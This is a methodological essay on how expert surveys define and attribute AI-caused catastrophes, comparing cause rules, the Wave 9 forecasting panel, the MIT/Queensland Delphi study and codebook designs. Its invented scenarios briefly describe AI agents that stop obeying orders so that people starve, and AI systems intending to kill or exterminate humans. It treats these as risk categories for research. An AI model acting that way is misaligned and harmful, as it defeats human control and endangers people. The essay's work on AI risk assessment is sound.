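| An AI system starts a nuclear war that generals were about to start | 1 | Yes | No | Yes |
| A nuclear war in which AI plays no part | 2 | No | No | No |
| **Attributed to AI** | **of 12** | **4** | **6** | **9** |

AI's share of the risk is 33% as a direct cause, 50% as a necessary cause and 75% as a contributing factor.

To apply the direct-cause rule, which seems the simplest, a coder has to decide which event counts as the direct cause. If it is the last physical event, a virus is the direct cause of the deaths even when an AI system released it, and hardly any catastrophe counts as caused by AI. The table instead treats the last decision as the direct cause. Attackers decided to release the pathogen, so AI was not the direct cause, however much it helped them. The rule therefore excludes most misuse, which is a large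 part of what people worry about.

The necessary-cause rule is closer to what a government wants to know when it considers restricting AI, because it depends on what would happen without the technology. That is hard to judge for a particular attack, but an expert can more easily compare the overall chance of such an attack with and without AI. If the chance is 4% with AI and 1% without it, AI accounts for 3 of the 4 percentage points, even if nobody could tell which attacks it made possible.

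This rule can also give strange results. In the nuclear example, AI starts the war but isn't a necessary cause, because the generals would have started one anyway. But if two countries went to war over AI chip factories, AI would be a necessary cause even if neither side used it. The 2020 survey put such wars in its separate war category.

Counting AI as a cause whenever it contributes avoids such puzzles, but the category keeps growing as people use AI for more things. Electricity plays some part in almost every modern disaster, so a category of electrical disasters would be of little use. If AI becomes as common, the share of catastrophes attributed to it could approach 100% even if AI made none of them more likely.

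Some experts seem to have reasoned this way. According to the institute, those who assigned AI a high share argued that it is becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that one without AI is hard to imagine. Those who gave it a lower share disagreed and treated the main non-AI routes as substantial risks of their own.

The experts may disagree about what counts as an AI-caused pandemic or about how AI will affect the risk. One expert may think AI will be involved in every future pandemic, and would attribute a high share of pandemics to AI only if contributing factors count. Another may think AI will make pandemics much more likely, and would attribute a high share to AI under the necessary-cause rule too. Either could write that AI is entangled with everything, so that answer doesn't show which view the expert holds.

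Labels alone probably do not explain the gap between 67% and 30%, because each expert presumably applied the same rule about what counts as caused by AI to both slow and rapid progress. But a broad rule would widen the gap, because AI would contribute to more events if it could do almost everything than if it remained an assistant.

### What the question called it

The institute has described the Wave 9 question in several ways. In its summary, it first calls the event a catastrophe "directly caused by AI" and then reports forecasts of an "AI-related" catastrophe. In the September post on automated forecasts, it calls the same results "AI-related" in one place and "AI-caused" in another. The expert in the example should answer 4% if the question is about catastrophes directly caused by AI, but could answer 9% if it is about any AI-related catastrophe.

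That post also reports forecasts from four language models, which estimated the chance of a catastrophe with AI as "the proximate cause". This wording sounds narrower than "AI-related", and the institute says only that the experts' question was "similar". Yet the models' medians for 2100 were 12.3% for AI and 19% for any cause, a ratio of about 65%, while the experts' medians without a scenario were 5% and 10%, a ratio of 50%. The narrower wording evidently did not lead to a smaller share for AI. The models may have given AI a higher risk than the experts did, or applied "proximate" loosely.

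In earlier waves, some panelists read a rule loosely even when the institute had spelled it out. In Wave 2, panelists estimated the chance that AI would solve or "substantially assist" in solving one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous math problems. The criteria required a contribution "likely not producible without AI", which is a necessary-cause rule. Panelists with high forecasts still tended to count any meaningful help, while those with low forecasts tended to read the phrase strictly. Panelists also disagreed about what makes a drug "AI-discovered", and one asked whether older statistical methods count as AI. In Wave 3, the institute dropped a question about AI in schools from its analysis because forecasters had understood it in opposite ways.

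The Forecasting Research Institute may ask the panel the catastrophe questions again, since it repeats some questions. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports new answers in Wave 8 to a question from Wave 1. If a future wave words the event differently, a change in the median could reflect the new wording as easily as a change of opinion.

Wave 9's design also makes it possible to measure AI's effect without attributing any catastrophe to it. The institute notes that its scenarios can be used to estimate part of the additional risk from rapid progress. To do this, one can take each expert's probability of a catastrophe from *any* cause under rapid progress and subtract the same expert's probability under slow progress. If rapid progress makes a pandemic from an AI-designed pathogen more likely, that adds to the difference, regardless of how anyone classifies the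 pandemic. If AI also prevents disasters, for example by speeding up vaccine development, that reduces the difference.

The result would be the additional risk in a world with rapid progress, which isn't exactly the risk that the progress causes, because such a world might also have fiercer competition between countries, which could both speed up AI and make war more likely. The comparison also leaves out any danger AI poses in the slow scenario. Still, it depends much less on how experts label events than the two-thirds figure does. The published summary gives the any-cause median only for rapid progress, at 15%, so readers cannot make the comparison from it.

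## A study of 272 experts that fixed its categories beforehand

The Wave 9 forecasters had to decide for themselves what counted as an AI-related catastrophe. In late 2025, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Queensland instead gave 272 experts a list of 24 AI risks, each with a written definition, and asked how much harm each would cause by 2030. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) report in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* that the experts gave 18 of the 24 at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm. But the same event can fall under several of the risks, and "catastrophic" covers both a million deaths and a $100 billion loss. The results are therefore little help in estimating the overall chance of a catastrophe, or the chance that a million people die.

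### Three rounds and 100 points

Saeri and colleagues used the Delphi method, a survey in several rounds in which experts answer anonymously, see what the others answered and why, and can then revise their answers. The method is meant to clear up misunderstandings and let people weigh an argument without knowing who made it. The three rounds took place in September, October and November 2025, and 214 of the 272 experts completed all of them.

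MIT FutureTech, one of the research groups behind the study, reproduces the question. For each risk, experts spread 100 points over five levels of harm (negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic) according to how likely they thought each level was between 2025 and 2030. They did this once for "business as usual", with no additional measures against AI risks, and once for "pragmatic mitigations", in which governments and organisations make cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks. The researchers kept the second description short and acknowledge that experts may have imagined different policies.

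The points also give an average severity, with the levels numbered from 1 to 5. In an example from MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood*, an expert who gives the five levels 20, 30, 30, 15 and 5 points has an average of

0.20 × 1 + 0.30 × 2 + 0.30 × 3 + 0.15 × 4 + 0.05 × 5 = 2.55

The table shows the five risks with the highest average severity, plus environmental harm. PPC Land's *How AI could damage the planet and break society before 2030* gives the business-as-usual figure for environmental harm.

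| Risk | Experts in this field | Average severity | Catastrophic harm, business as usual | Catastrophic harm, with mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 68 | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Power centralisation | 80 | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False information | 71 | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5–10% |
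| Environmental harm | 34 | At most 3.44 | 17% | 12% |

With mitigations, five of the 24 risks stay above 10%. These are the four in the table and "inequality and unemployment", which is at 11%. The other 19 stay between 5% and 10%.

The risks rank differently by average severity than by probability of catastrophe. Competitive dynamics ties for first on average severity, but environmental harm has a slightly higher chance of being catastrophic. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* reports that five risks "stood out with higher probabilities", but its list is the top five by average severity. Ranking by probability would replace false information with environmental harm.

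The second column matters because experts rated only the risks they knew about, about 8 of the 24 on average. The figure for environmental harm comes from at most 34 people.

### Where the list came from

The panel had no part in drawing up the categories. For *The AI Risk Repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) collected published lists of AI risks and coded their entries, much as other teams code survey answers. The first version had 777 risks from 43 lists, and by March 2026 the database had grown to 1,725 risks from 74 documents. The team started with an existing classification and changed it until all the relevant risks fitted. The resulting classification has seven broad domains, such as misinformation, divided into the 24 risks that the experts rated.

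Slattery and colleagues have not tested whether people outside the team would sort new risks the same way, so they have no figure for coder agreement. In La Malfa and colleagues' test, one category became an unofficial catch-all. That is a reason for caution here, because the category has the same name as one of these seven domains, "AI system safety, failures, and limitations".

Slattery and colleagues also built a separate classification by cause, which records whether a human or an AI system is responsible, whether the outcome is intended, and whether it occurs before or after deployment. It works like the list of features used for the interview scenarios. The Delphi study used only the other classification, which is meant to describe effects but includes "competitive dynamics" and "governance failure". Both cause other harms, so they are almost bound to overlap with the rest of the list.

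The researchers are inconsistent about whether the categories are mutually exclusive. Saeri and colleagues write in a supplement that the taxonomy was designed to be mutually exclusive, which was important because experts had to rate clearly distinct risks. In a footnote to the main text, they concede that dangerous capabilities and weapons "overlap in practice". Slattery and colleagues state that the domains are not mutually exclusive. They assigned each published risk to the category that fitted best, which prevents double counting in a database but does not stop an expert from thinking of the same disaster under several headings.

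### One pandemic under four headings

Suppose a company racing a competitor releases an AI model without proper testing. A terrorist group uses the model to design a pathogen, and more than a million people die. This event fits the weapons and cyberattacks category because the group used AI to make a weapon, and the dangerous capabilities category because the model could design one. It also fits competitive dynamics, because the race led to the hasty release, and governance failure, because no regulator prevented it. An expert who gives this event a 5% chance, and expects no other catastrophe, could reasonably answer 5% to all four questions. The answers would add up to 20%, although the expert thinks the chance of a catastrophe is 5%.

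MIT Sloan's press release *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) warns against combining the figures for this reason. Saeri and colleagues add that they did not ask about the chance of at least one catastrophe and that catastrophic outcomes are probably correlated. Correlation is a separate problem from overlap, but it also makes the chance of at least one catastrophe lower than the sum. For example, a war could bring both a devastating cyberattack and an authoritarian takeover, which are two distinct catastrophes that tend to occur together.

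For overlapping categories, the published figures only place the total between 21.5%, the largest single figure, and 100%. The upper bound is 100% because the six business-as-usual figures in the table add up to about 107%, and all 18 risks above 10% add up to more than 225%.

With mitigations, the range is 12% to 100%. The two ranges overlap so much that the bounds alone can't show that mitigations reduce the total risk, although on average the experts judged every risk to be less severe with them.

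If the 18 risks were independent, the chance of catastrophe within five years would be at least 91%, but the researchers reject that assumption. Even the lower bound of 21.5% strictly applies only to the experts who rated dangerous capabilities, since each risk had a different group of raters.

In the University of Queensland's *Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes* (2026), co-author Michael Noetel says the experts see "at least a 10 per cent probability" of catastrophic outcomes from AI. This is a safe way to combine the figures because the total probability can't be lower than that of any single risk, but it makes the 10% a minimum rather than an estimate of the total.

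### A million deaths or $100 billion

The top level of the severity scale is itself a very broad category. Experts had a table of ten kinds of harm, and if several applied, they were supposed to use the highest level that any of them reached. Harm is catastrophic if more than a million people die, losses reach $100 billion, several countries lose power, people everywhere lose their privacy, or democracy collapses globally, even if nobody dies.

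Experts did not divide their points by kind of harm, so a 21% chance of catastrophe from weapons and cyberattacks is compatible with any chance of a million deaths from 0% to 21%. An expert who gave 21 points might mean 20 for an expensive cyberattack and 1 for a million deaths, or the reverse.

Financial losses are also a comparatively easy way to reach the top level. "Substantial" harm ends at 99 deaths or $100 million, about $1 million per death, while "catastrophic" harm starts at a million deaths or $100 billion, only $100,000 per death. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the levels may not be equivalent across kinds of harm, and suggest that permanent authoritarian rule might be closer to 100 million deaths than to one million.

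The financial threshold was originally $10 billion. In a pilot with six experts, participants objected that some risks already cost more than that every year, so the researchers raised it to $100 billion. They kept the upper limit of "severe" at $10 billion, so a loss of $50 billion now falls between the two levels. One panelist asked which level to choose for such a loss. Moving the threshold reclassifies possible futures, just as moving a scenario to another category does. The researchers warn that small changes could push individual risks above or below 10%.

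Deaths, financial losses, or damage to democracy or privacy could each meet the definition, but some press coverage did not make this clear. Axios opens by putting the odds at one in five that AI will acquire dangerous weapons capabilities or do harm that "could kill millions", though it later correctly lists financial losses and "intangible impacts" as alternatives. The experts estimated only how much harm would result. They did not give a probability that millions would die or that AI would gain dangerous capabilities. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* presents the harms as alternatives from the start.

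### What the experts thought they were rating

Saeri and colleagues published three to five written comments for each risk, which show whether experts read the categories as intended. They chose the comments partly for being representative. Because the comments are anonymous and several may come from the same person, they can show that someone read a question in a certain way, but not how many experts did.

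The definition of false information covers AI systems that spread falsehoods "inadvertently". One expert justified a rating in this category with the cost of scams, which the definitions put under fraud. Another cited governments that stay in power through lies, which the definitions put under disinformation. Under dangerous capabilities, an expert cited casualties from AI-enhanced drones in Ukraine, although the researchers' rule puts harm that requires a human to use AI as a weapon under weapons and cyberattacks.

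Experts also disagreed about how to rate risks that cause harm by leading to other risks. One gave governance failure a 40% chance of catastrophic harm because it leads to racing and unsafe deployment. Another gave lack of transparency only a low chance, arguing that its effects were better counted under the risks that follow from it. If both had applied the same rule, at least one of these ratings would have been very different.

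The question did not specify whether $100 billion meant losses from one disaster or total losses over five years. Several comments mention a catastrophic threshold of $20 billion *a year*, which is presumably $100 billion divided by five. On that reading, ordinary crime could reach the threshold. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that losses from cyber-enabled crime reported to the FBI were nearly $21 billion in 2025, and five such years would total nearly $105 billion. Much of that crime doesn't involve AI, but the FBI's figure also leaves out most of the world. An expert who added up losses this way could consider a catastrophe almost certain, while one who imagined a single event might consider it unlikely.

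The question also didn't specify whether to subtract benefits from losses. An expert on inequality pointed out that if a million software engineers earning $100,000 a year each lost a year's work, the loss would reach $100 billion and count as catastrophic, even in a future that was good overall.

The fixed categories failed most clearly for AI welfare. This risk concerns the treatment of AI systems that might be sentient, but none of the ten kinds of harm can happen to an AI system. The researchers told experts to adapt the human rights column. Some rated harm to AI systems, while others considered harm to people who wrongly believe a machine has feelings. Saeri and colleagues left this risk out of their main charts and caution that its low ratings do not mean experts find it unimportant.

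The comments come from the second and third rounds, so these readings persisted through at least one round of feedback. Seeing other people's reasons can correct a misunderstanding only if somebody notices it, and a panelist who read about the cost of scams may have found the argument convincing.

### Why the forecasting panel's figures are lower

The Wave 9 panel gave an AI-related catastrophe by 2030 a median probability of 0.08% with slow AI progress and 1% with rapid progress. In the Delphi study, a single risk reached 21.5%. The two studies differed in their definitions, panels and question formats.

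The definition probably explains most of the gap. The Wave 9 catastrophe had to kill more than 10% of humanity, or about 800 million people, while the Delphi threshold was a million deaths or any of the nine alternatives. The panel also forecast a much smaller event, with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. Its median chance of that event by 2050 was 62%, with a 25% chance that such an event, if it occurred, would come by 2031. Multiplying the two gives roughly 15% by 2031, which is only an approximation but falls within the range of the Delphi figures in the table. Changing the definition therefore raised the same panel's estimate at least fifteenfold.

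The makeup of the panels may explain some of what remains. Saeri and colleagues recruited specialists in AI risk, some of whom nominated themselves, and had them rate the risks in their own fields. People tend to specialise in a danger they take seriously. Saeri and colleagues cite earlier research in which such experts gave extreme outcomes higher probabilities than superforecasters did. Nobody from outside a field rated the severity of its risks, so the study can't show how large this effect was.

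The form of the question could also have raised the figures. An even split of 100 points over five levels gives 20 to "catastrophic", close to the highest results. In the simple model of partition dependence, someone who considered a catastrophe impossible but gave the even split a weight of 0.25 would answer 5%, which was the lowest figure for any of the 24 risks with mitigations. The model doesn't fit every expert. One gave unfair discrimination 70 points for substantial harm, 30 for severe harm and none for catastrophic harm, which shows no pull towards 20.

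The Delphi figures are also means, while the Wave 9 figures are medians. That alone can make a threefold difference, as it did for the basic extinction question in AI Impacts' 2023 survey.

Saeri and colleagues consider their results consistent with forecasts from forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude". That is a weak test, since it would allow the true chance of catastrophic harm from dangerous capabilities to be about 2% instead of 21.5%.

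### The case for a fixed list

A fixed list makes results comparable. MIT researchers already use this taxonomy to sort more than 1,400 AI incidents and to examine over 1,000 laws, standards and other documents. They can therefore check whether laws address the risks experts consider severe, which would be much harder with categories drawn from one panel's answers. They can also measure how opinions change by repeating the study with the same list.

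The list also covers more risks than most people would think of. The documents Slattery and colleagues collected mention 8 of the 24 risks on average, and only 7% of the documents mention risks from AI systems interacting. An open question would probably draw few answers about these risks. In the fault-tree experiments, even mechanics gave too little weight to causes missing from the diagram. With a fixed list, the researchers got around a hundred people to rate these risks.

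A survey with a fixed list can also collect an answer about every risk from every expert, whereas an open question gives no rating for risks a respondent leaves out. In the Delphi study, all 272 experts picked up to three top concerns from the full list, but they estimated severity only in their own fields. Weapons and cyberattacks was the most common concern, at 26.8%. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth among the top concerns and twentieth in severity.

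But the headline result depends on how finely the list divides the risks. If the researchers had merged the "weapons" and "dangerous capabilities" categories, "18 of 24" would have become 17 of 23. If they had split weapons into cyber, biological and autonomous weapons, and each had received 7%, the result would have been 17 of 26. A taxonomy compiled from publications has more categories where earlier writers drew more distinctions, which may have little to do with where the danger is.

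The list also has no catch-all category and no way to record combinations of risks. One expert's greatest worry was that a few AI companies would gather enormous amounts of data and sell it to a government for surveillance. Another expected people to lose control over their lives through interactions among millions of AI agents. Both had to choose separate risks from the list and explain the connection in a comment. Categories drawn from such answers could keep linked risks together, and would show which combinations experts have in mind.

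Those categories would also have weaknesses, since they would depend on what people mentioned and who coded the answers. The Delphi study allows a partial comparison of the two approaches because Saeri and colleagues have made their data public. Another team could code the comments by the chain of events they describe and the kind of harm that made those events catastrophic, then check which of the 24 ratings refer to the same scenario. The comparison couldn't cover cases where experts left no comment.

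## Designing the questions and the codebook

A survey in two waves can combine the freedom of an open question with the complete ratings of a fixed list. In the first wave, experts describe scenarios in their own words and give each a probability, and the researchers then build categories from the answers. In the second, the experts check how the researchers categorized their answers and give a probability for each category. Researchers in ecology, biological engineering and forecasting have tried most of these steps separately.

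### Defining the event

Suppose a team defines an AI catastrophe as a single disaster before 2100 that kills more than 10% of all people and would not have happened without AI. It can add rulings on borderline cases:

- Attackers release a virus that they could not have made without AI: counts.
- Two countries fight a nuclear war over AI chip factories, and neither uses AI to fight it: counts.
- A nuclear war breaks out that a better AI system might have prevented: does not count.
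- A permanent dictatorship relies on AI surveillance but kills few people: does not count.

A precise definition can still miss relevant cases. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) asked about AI reducing the world's population to below 5,000 before 2100. They counted events that would have been extremely unlikely "but for" substantial involvement of AI in the preceding year. The time limit excludes remote contributions, but it might also exclude an extinction caused by a virus that attackers designed with AI and then stored for two years.

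Reviewers can miss ambiguities in survey questions. In *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* (2018), Hemming, Walshe and colleagues had 76 people forecast 14 measurements on the Great Barrier Reef, such as the density of a coral-eating starfish. The agencies that collect the data had reviewed the questions for clarity, but two were still ambiguous, which apparently led to widely differing answers. The researchers clarified both before the second round.

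Showing experts borderline cases may influence their answers. An expert who has just read about a virus, for example, may write about one. The team could show only the definition at first and add the borderline cases after the experts have written their answers. Experts could then withdraw any scenario that doesn't count. Some will have wasted a few minutes, but the borderline cases won't have influenced their free-text answers.

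### The first wave

Each expert gives a total probability of catastrophe, describes up to three scenarios with a probability for each, and says what the remaining probability covers. Only the first catastrophe counts, so the scenario probabilities can be added up. Here are the answers of four invented experts.

| Expert | Scenario | Probability, in % |
|---|---|---|
| Ada | "Companies hand everything to AI agents. The agents stop taking orders and people starve." | 6 |
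| | Remainder: "War, but everyone already worries about that." | 1 |
| | Remainder: "Something nobody has thought of." | 1 |
| Ben | "Automated defences turn a border clash into a nuclear war." | 3 |
| | Remainder, not explained | 1 |
| Carla | "A government attacks its rival's power grid with AI-written malware. It spreads, and grids fail worldwide." | 5 |
| | "Terrorists release a virus designed by AI." | 3 |
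| | Remainder, not explained | 2 |
| Dev | "A virus designed by AI escapes from a laboratory." | 1 |
| | Remainder, not explained | 1 |

The free text comes before any list because people who have seen a list tend to answer from it. Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, in *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, similarly hold back background information until after the first estimates because experts can anchor even on irrelevant numbers. But open questions are hard to answer. Some of the AI safety researchers interviewed in 2023 and 2024 had no definite scenario to offer even when pressed. The form should therefore let people put all of their probability under "no particular scenario" and explain why.

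Experts also need to know how broad or specific their answers should be. In *A transatlantic perspective on 20 emerging issues in biological engineering*, Wintle, Boehm and colleagues (2017) showed survey participants one topic at five levels of breadth, from research that can be used for both benefit and harm down to one symposium on a moratorium. They asked for issues at about the middle level, because broad issues contain many narrow ones and typically score higher. A catastrophe survey could do the same with an example from another field, such as the ways a dam can fail, to avoid suggesting an answer.

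Asking respondents to give a probability for each scenario they described would have shown how much of the "other" probability in the 2020 survey went to the takeovers they described. But an expert may give the probability of the exact story, which gets less likely with every added detail, so it helps to ask for the chance of "this or something very similar".

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, discuss the same trade-off in models of AI-assisted cyberattacks. Smaller steps are easier to estimate and show what drives the risk. But experts may imagine different mechanisms for each step, and a list of pathways will miss some that an expert's overall judgement would have included. This is a good reason to ask experts for an overall estimate before asking them about its parts.

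Asking what the remainder contains lets the team move one of Ada's points to war, which she had left out because it seemed too obvious. But people may invent something to fill the box, so "nothing in particular" should be an acceptable answer.

Leaving out the remainder would be worse. Risk modellers use a similar category, a "leak" term, for pathways that are not in the model. Murray and colleagues acknowledge its importance but set it to zero for simplicity. If a model has two independent routes to a disaster, with probabilities of 10% and 5%, the total risk is 1 − 0.90 × 0.95 = 14.5%. Adding a 5% leak would raise it to 1 − 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 18.8%.

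### Checking the categories

The researchers draft three categories from these answers (takeover, war and pandemic), plus "anything else". They put Carla's malware scenario under war because a government starts it with a hostile act. When Carla sees this, she objects that no war follows in her scenario and that most of the deaths occur in countries that had nothing to do with the attack. The researchers add a category for infrastructure collapse and limit war to cases where armies fight.

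Experts have changed researchers' categories in this way before. *The bii4africa dataset of faunal and floral population intactness estimates* covers Africa's major land uses and is based on experts' estimates for whole groups of species. The lead expert first presented the draft groups, which ranged from six for primates to 33 for plants, and the feedback led to revisions in many cases.

It is safer to let experts correct the facts of their scenarios, as Carla did, but have the researchers assign the categories using the same rules for everyone. If experts chose their own categories, Dev might want his laboratory escape under "accident" while Carla was content to have her scenario about terrorists under "pandemic", and the categories would soon mean something different for each person.

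### Estimating again on the new list

In the second wave, all four experts give a probability for each category. The table shows each expert's corrected first answer and then the new one. A dash means that the expert did not mention the category, which is not the same as giving it 0%.

| Probability, in % | Takeover | War | Infrastructure collapse | Pandemic | Anything else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
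| Ada | 6 → 5 | 1 → 2 | – → 1 | – → 1 | 1 → 1 | 8 → 10 |
| Ben | – → 1 | 3 → 3 | – → 0 | – → 1 | 1 → 0 | 4 → 5 |
| Carla | – → 1 | – → 1 | 5 → 5 | 3 → 3 | 2 → 1 | 10 → 11 |
| Dev | – → 0 | – → 0 | – → 0 | 1 → 1 | 1 → 1 | 2 → 2 |

The next table gives the means at each stage, with dashes in the first wave counted as zero.

| Mean probability, in % | First coding | After the experts' corrections | After the second wave |
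|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.75 |
| War | 2.25 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Infrastructure collapse | – | 1.25 | 1.5 |
| Pandemic | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Anything else | 1.25 | 1.25 | 0.75 |
| **Total** | **6** | **6** | **7** |

A team that published only the first column would report war as the experts' greatest worry because it had misunderstood one answer. Carla's correction puts takeover first without changing anyone's probabilities. The third column differs because the experts have given new numbers.

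The new numbers may not be better. Carla may have given war 1% because the list reminded her of a real danger, or because she felt she had to fill an empty row. The total may have risen because people tend to give an event a higher probability when its parts are named. The team could ask experts to keep their first total and only divide it differently, but then nobody could add probability for a danger they had forgotten. Asking experts to explain each changed figure in a sentence would at least show which changes they had a reason for.

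Giving different lists to random halves of the sample would measure the effect of the list directly. One half might see "takeover" as a single entry, while the other sees "sudden takeover" and "gradual takeover". This adds little work for each expert but needs a large sample. Suppose takeover's share of each expert's total has a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. With 75 experts, the 95% margin of error for the difference between the halves is about 9 points, so only a large effect would be detectable. With 272 experts, it is about 5 points.

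### What a second round does

The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) is a widely tested procedure for asking experts the same questions twice. Experts first study the questions and answer them privately. They then see everyone's estimates under codenames, discuss them, and answer privately again. An analyst averages the second answers. The discussion is meant for sharing evidence and finding out whether people understood a question differently. Hemming and colleagues explicitly do not want it to produce a consensus.

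In the guide, experts estimate an event's probability by giving the lowest plausible figure, then the highest, then a best guess. The extremes come first so that experts consider reasons for both before settling on a number. Ada might answer 1%, 15% and 6% for takeover, which would show that her 6% and Ben's 3% for war are not very precise. Jiang, Baribeau and colleagues (2026), in *A primer on expert elicitation with IDEA*, adapt the method to clinical trials for rare diseases. They recommend live video meetings, which are cheaper than workshops and in their experience keep experts more engaged than email.

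The Great Barrier Reef study is useful because researchers later measured the right answers for 13 of the 14 questions. Participants were reluctant to change their minds and revised a median of three best estimates. For the median participant, 67% of revisions made the estimate more accurate. The study had no control group that answered twice without feedback, so part of the improvement may have come from thinking about the questions again.

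This reluctance may lead Ada to keep a high figure for takeover in the survey's second wave because she wrote about it in the first. The team can check for this by inviting some experts to the second wave only. If the newcomers' figures for the categories are similar to those of the returning experts, the first wave probably had little influence. But the newcomers have to be as knowledgeable as the returning experts, and there are few experts on AI catastrophe.

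People also drop out, so before-and-after figures should cover only those who answered both times. In the reef study, 18 of the 76 participants withdrew after the first round, mostly because they had too many other commitments. If Dev left the invented survey after the first wave, the mean total would appear to rise by 2.7 points, from 6% for all four experts to 8.7% for the remaining three. The mean for Ada, Ben and Carla would actually rise by only 1.3 points, because it was already 7.3% in the first wave.

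A team will lose more experts as it asks more of them. Hemming and colleagues advise at most 15 to 20 questions in a day of face-to-face work. Five categories are well within that limit, but the 24 risks in the MIT and Queensland study would exceed it if every expert rated them all. Murray and colleagues needed up to a month of part-time work from each expert to complete one detailed risk model, which is more than most people will do for a survey.

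### When a scenario fits several categories

The invented codebook still needs a rule for an AI system that starts a war in order to take over. A precedence rule settles such cases by ordering the categories and filing each scenario under the first one that fits. Computer scientist Andrew Critch and mathematician Jacob Tsimerman use such a rule in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) to classify "omnicide", the killing of all or almost all humans. If no one intended to kill, they classify the omnicide as unintentional. Otherwise, they file it under the first group that had the intention, considering states, institutions, individuals and AI systems in that order.

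An omnicide counts as intentional if someone meant to kill even a few people and almost everyone died as a result, much as a court may treat bystanders' deaths as murder. Carla did not write whether the government in her malware scenario wanted to kill people in the rival country, so the researchers would have to ask her in the second wave. If it did, the scenario goes under states. If it only wanted to turn off the lights, the deaths are unintentional.

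Even the stories Critch and Tsimerman wrote to illustrate their categories could be classified differently. In the story for institutions, governments attack robotics companies, and a company responds by releasing a bioweapon that kills most people. A coder who thinks the governments' attacks also helped cause the deaths could file the story under states, which come earlier in the order of categories. In the story for AI, a war between humans kills a large portion of humanity before AI systems exterminate the rest. Critch and Tsimerman class it under AI because no human intended to kill everyone, but people who fight a war do intend to kill.

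The order can change the results a lot. Unintentional cases are separate by definition, so the order matters only for the other four categories. In an invented example, an expert gives 10% to omnicide, and several scenarios involve two parties that intend to kill.

| Who intends to kill? | Probability, in % | States first, AI last | AI first, states last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 2 | Unintentional | Unintentional |
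| A state | 1 | States | States |
| A state, then an AI system that kills the survivors | 3 | States | AI |
| A state and a company at war with each other | 1 | States | Institutions |
| A small group and the AI system it built | 1 | Individuals | AI |
| An AI system | 2 | AI | AI |

When states come first, as in Critch and Tsimerman's order, AI gets 2 of the 10 points and states get 5. When the order is reversed, AI gets 6 and states get 1, even though the expert's beliefs are the same.

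Precedence rules are still useful because they give percentages that add up and coders can apply them consistently. But the last category gets only the cases that fit nowhere else. A team can show what this leaves out by publishing two probabilities for each category, one for scenarios that fit only that category and one for all scenarios that fit it. Here AI would have 2% and 6%, so readers could see that the expert gives 4% to futures in which people and AI systems both intend to kill.

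### Letting experts build the list

In a horizon scan, experts suggest emerging issues and decide which to keep, so they do much of what researchers do in a survey. Wintle and colleagues ran one for biological engineering in 2016. *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020* (Kemp, Adam and colleagues, 2020) repeated it with a larger, more international group. In both, participants submitted two to five issues each, and the organisers merged duplicates. Participants then scored every issue anonymously, discussed the highest-scoring ones at a workshop and scored them again.

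| | 2017 scan | 2020 scan |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 27 | 38 |
| Issues after merging duplicates | 70 | 83 |
| Issues on the shortlist | 34 | 41 |
| Issues kept | 20 | 20 |

Participants could also change the issues during the process. In the 2017 scan, their feedback led the organisers to split one issue that combined two innovations and to merge two pairs of similar issues. Participants could save issues that were about to be dropped, and they saved two. At the end, they voted to replace "brain–machine interfaces" because it was not really biological engineering, in effect enforcing an event definition.

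Scores changed considerably between the rounds in 2020. Eleven of the final 20 issues had ranked outside the top 20 before the workshop, including four of the final top five. Kemp and colleagues take this as a sign that discussion changed people's views. It probably did, but only 25 of the 38 participants came to the workshop, so some of the change may be due to who was there to vote.

Kemp and colleagues also secretly asked two participants to propose more speculative issues. Six of their nine suggestions reached the shortlist, and four made the final list. Two ordinary participants would have had about one on the final list between them. A catastrophe survey could do the same in its first wave to find scenarios that most experts would be too cautious to write down. Those answers would have to be left out of the averages because the people who wrote them were playing a role.

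The scans are a poor model in one respect, because they score dangers partly on novelty and so give low scores to those everyone knows about. Ada's war scenario would probably never have reached a shortlist, but a survey of catastrophes needs to include it.

### Conditional trees

McCaslin and colleagues, at the Forecasting Research Institute, had experts break down a catastrophe into warning signs. They interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Interviewees gave their probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. They then named events with at least a 10% chance of happening that would change this probability, and estimated how much each event would change it. The result is a conditional tree, a diagram in which earlier events raise or lower the probability of later ones.

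The researchers turned the interviews into 75 precise questions. One topic, roughly "AI systems start taking away people's rights", became a list of thresholds for 2030. One is that AI systems freeze assets affecting at least 1% of a country's population for over a year.

They ranked the questions by how much each answer would be expected to change a forecaster's mind. For a simplified version of the calculation, suppose an expert puts the chance of extinction at 10% and the chance of seeing a certain warning sign at 20%. The extinction estimate would rise to 30% if the sign appeared and fall to 5% if it did not. The expected change is 0.20 × 20 + 0.80 × 5 = 8 percentage points. A sign that would raise the estimate to 60% but has only a 1% chance of appearing has an expected change of about 1 point.

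The experts' concerns differed from those on forecasting websites. Questions about alignment made up 20% of the new set, compared with 12% of popular questions on two platforms, and questions about concrete harms from AI made up 20%, compared with 7%. The new questions for 2030 were nine times as informative on average, though that comparison relies on eight forecasters. The interviewees were atypical, since 13 of the 21 put the risk of extinction above 10%.

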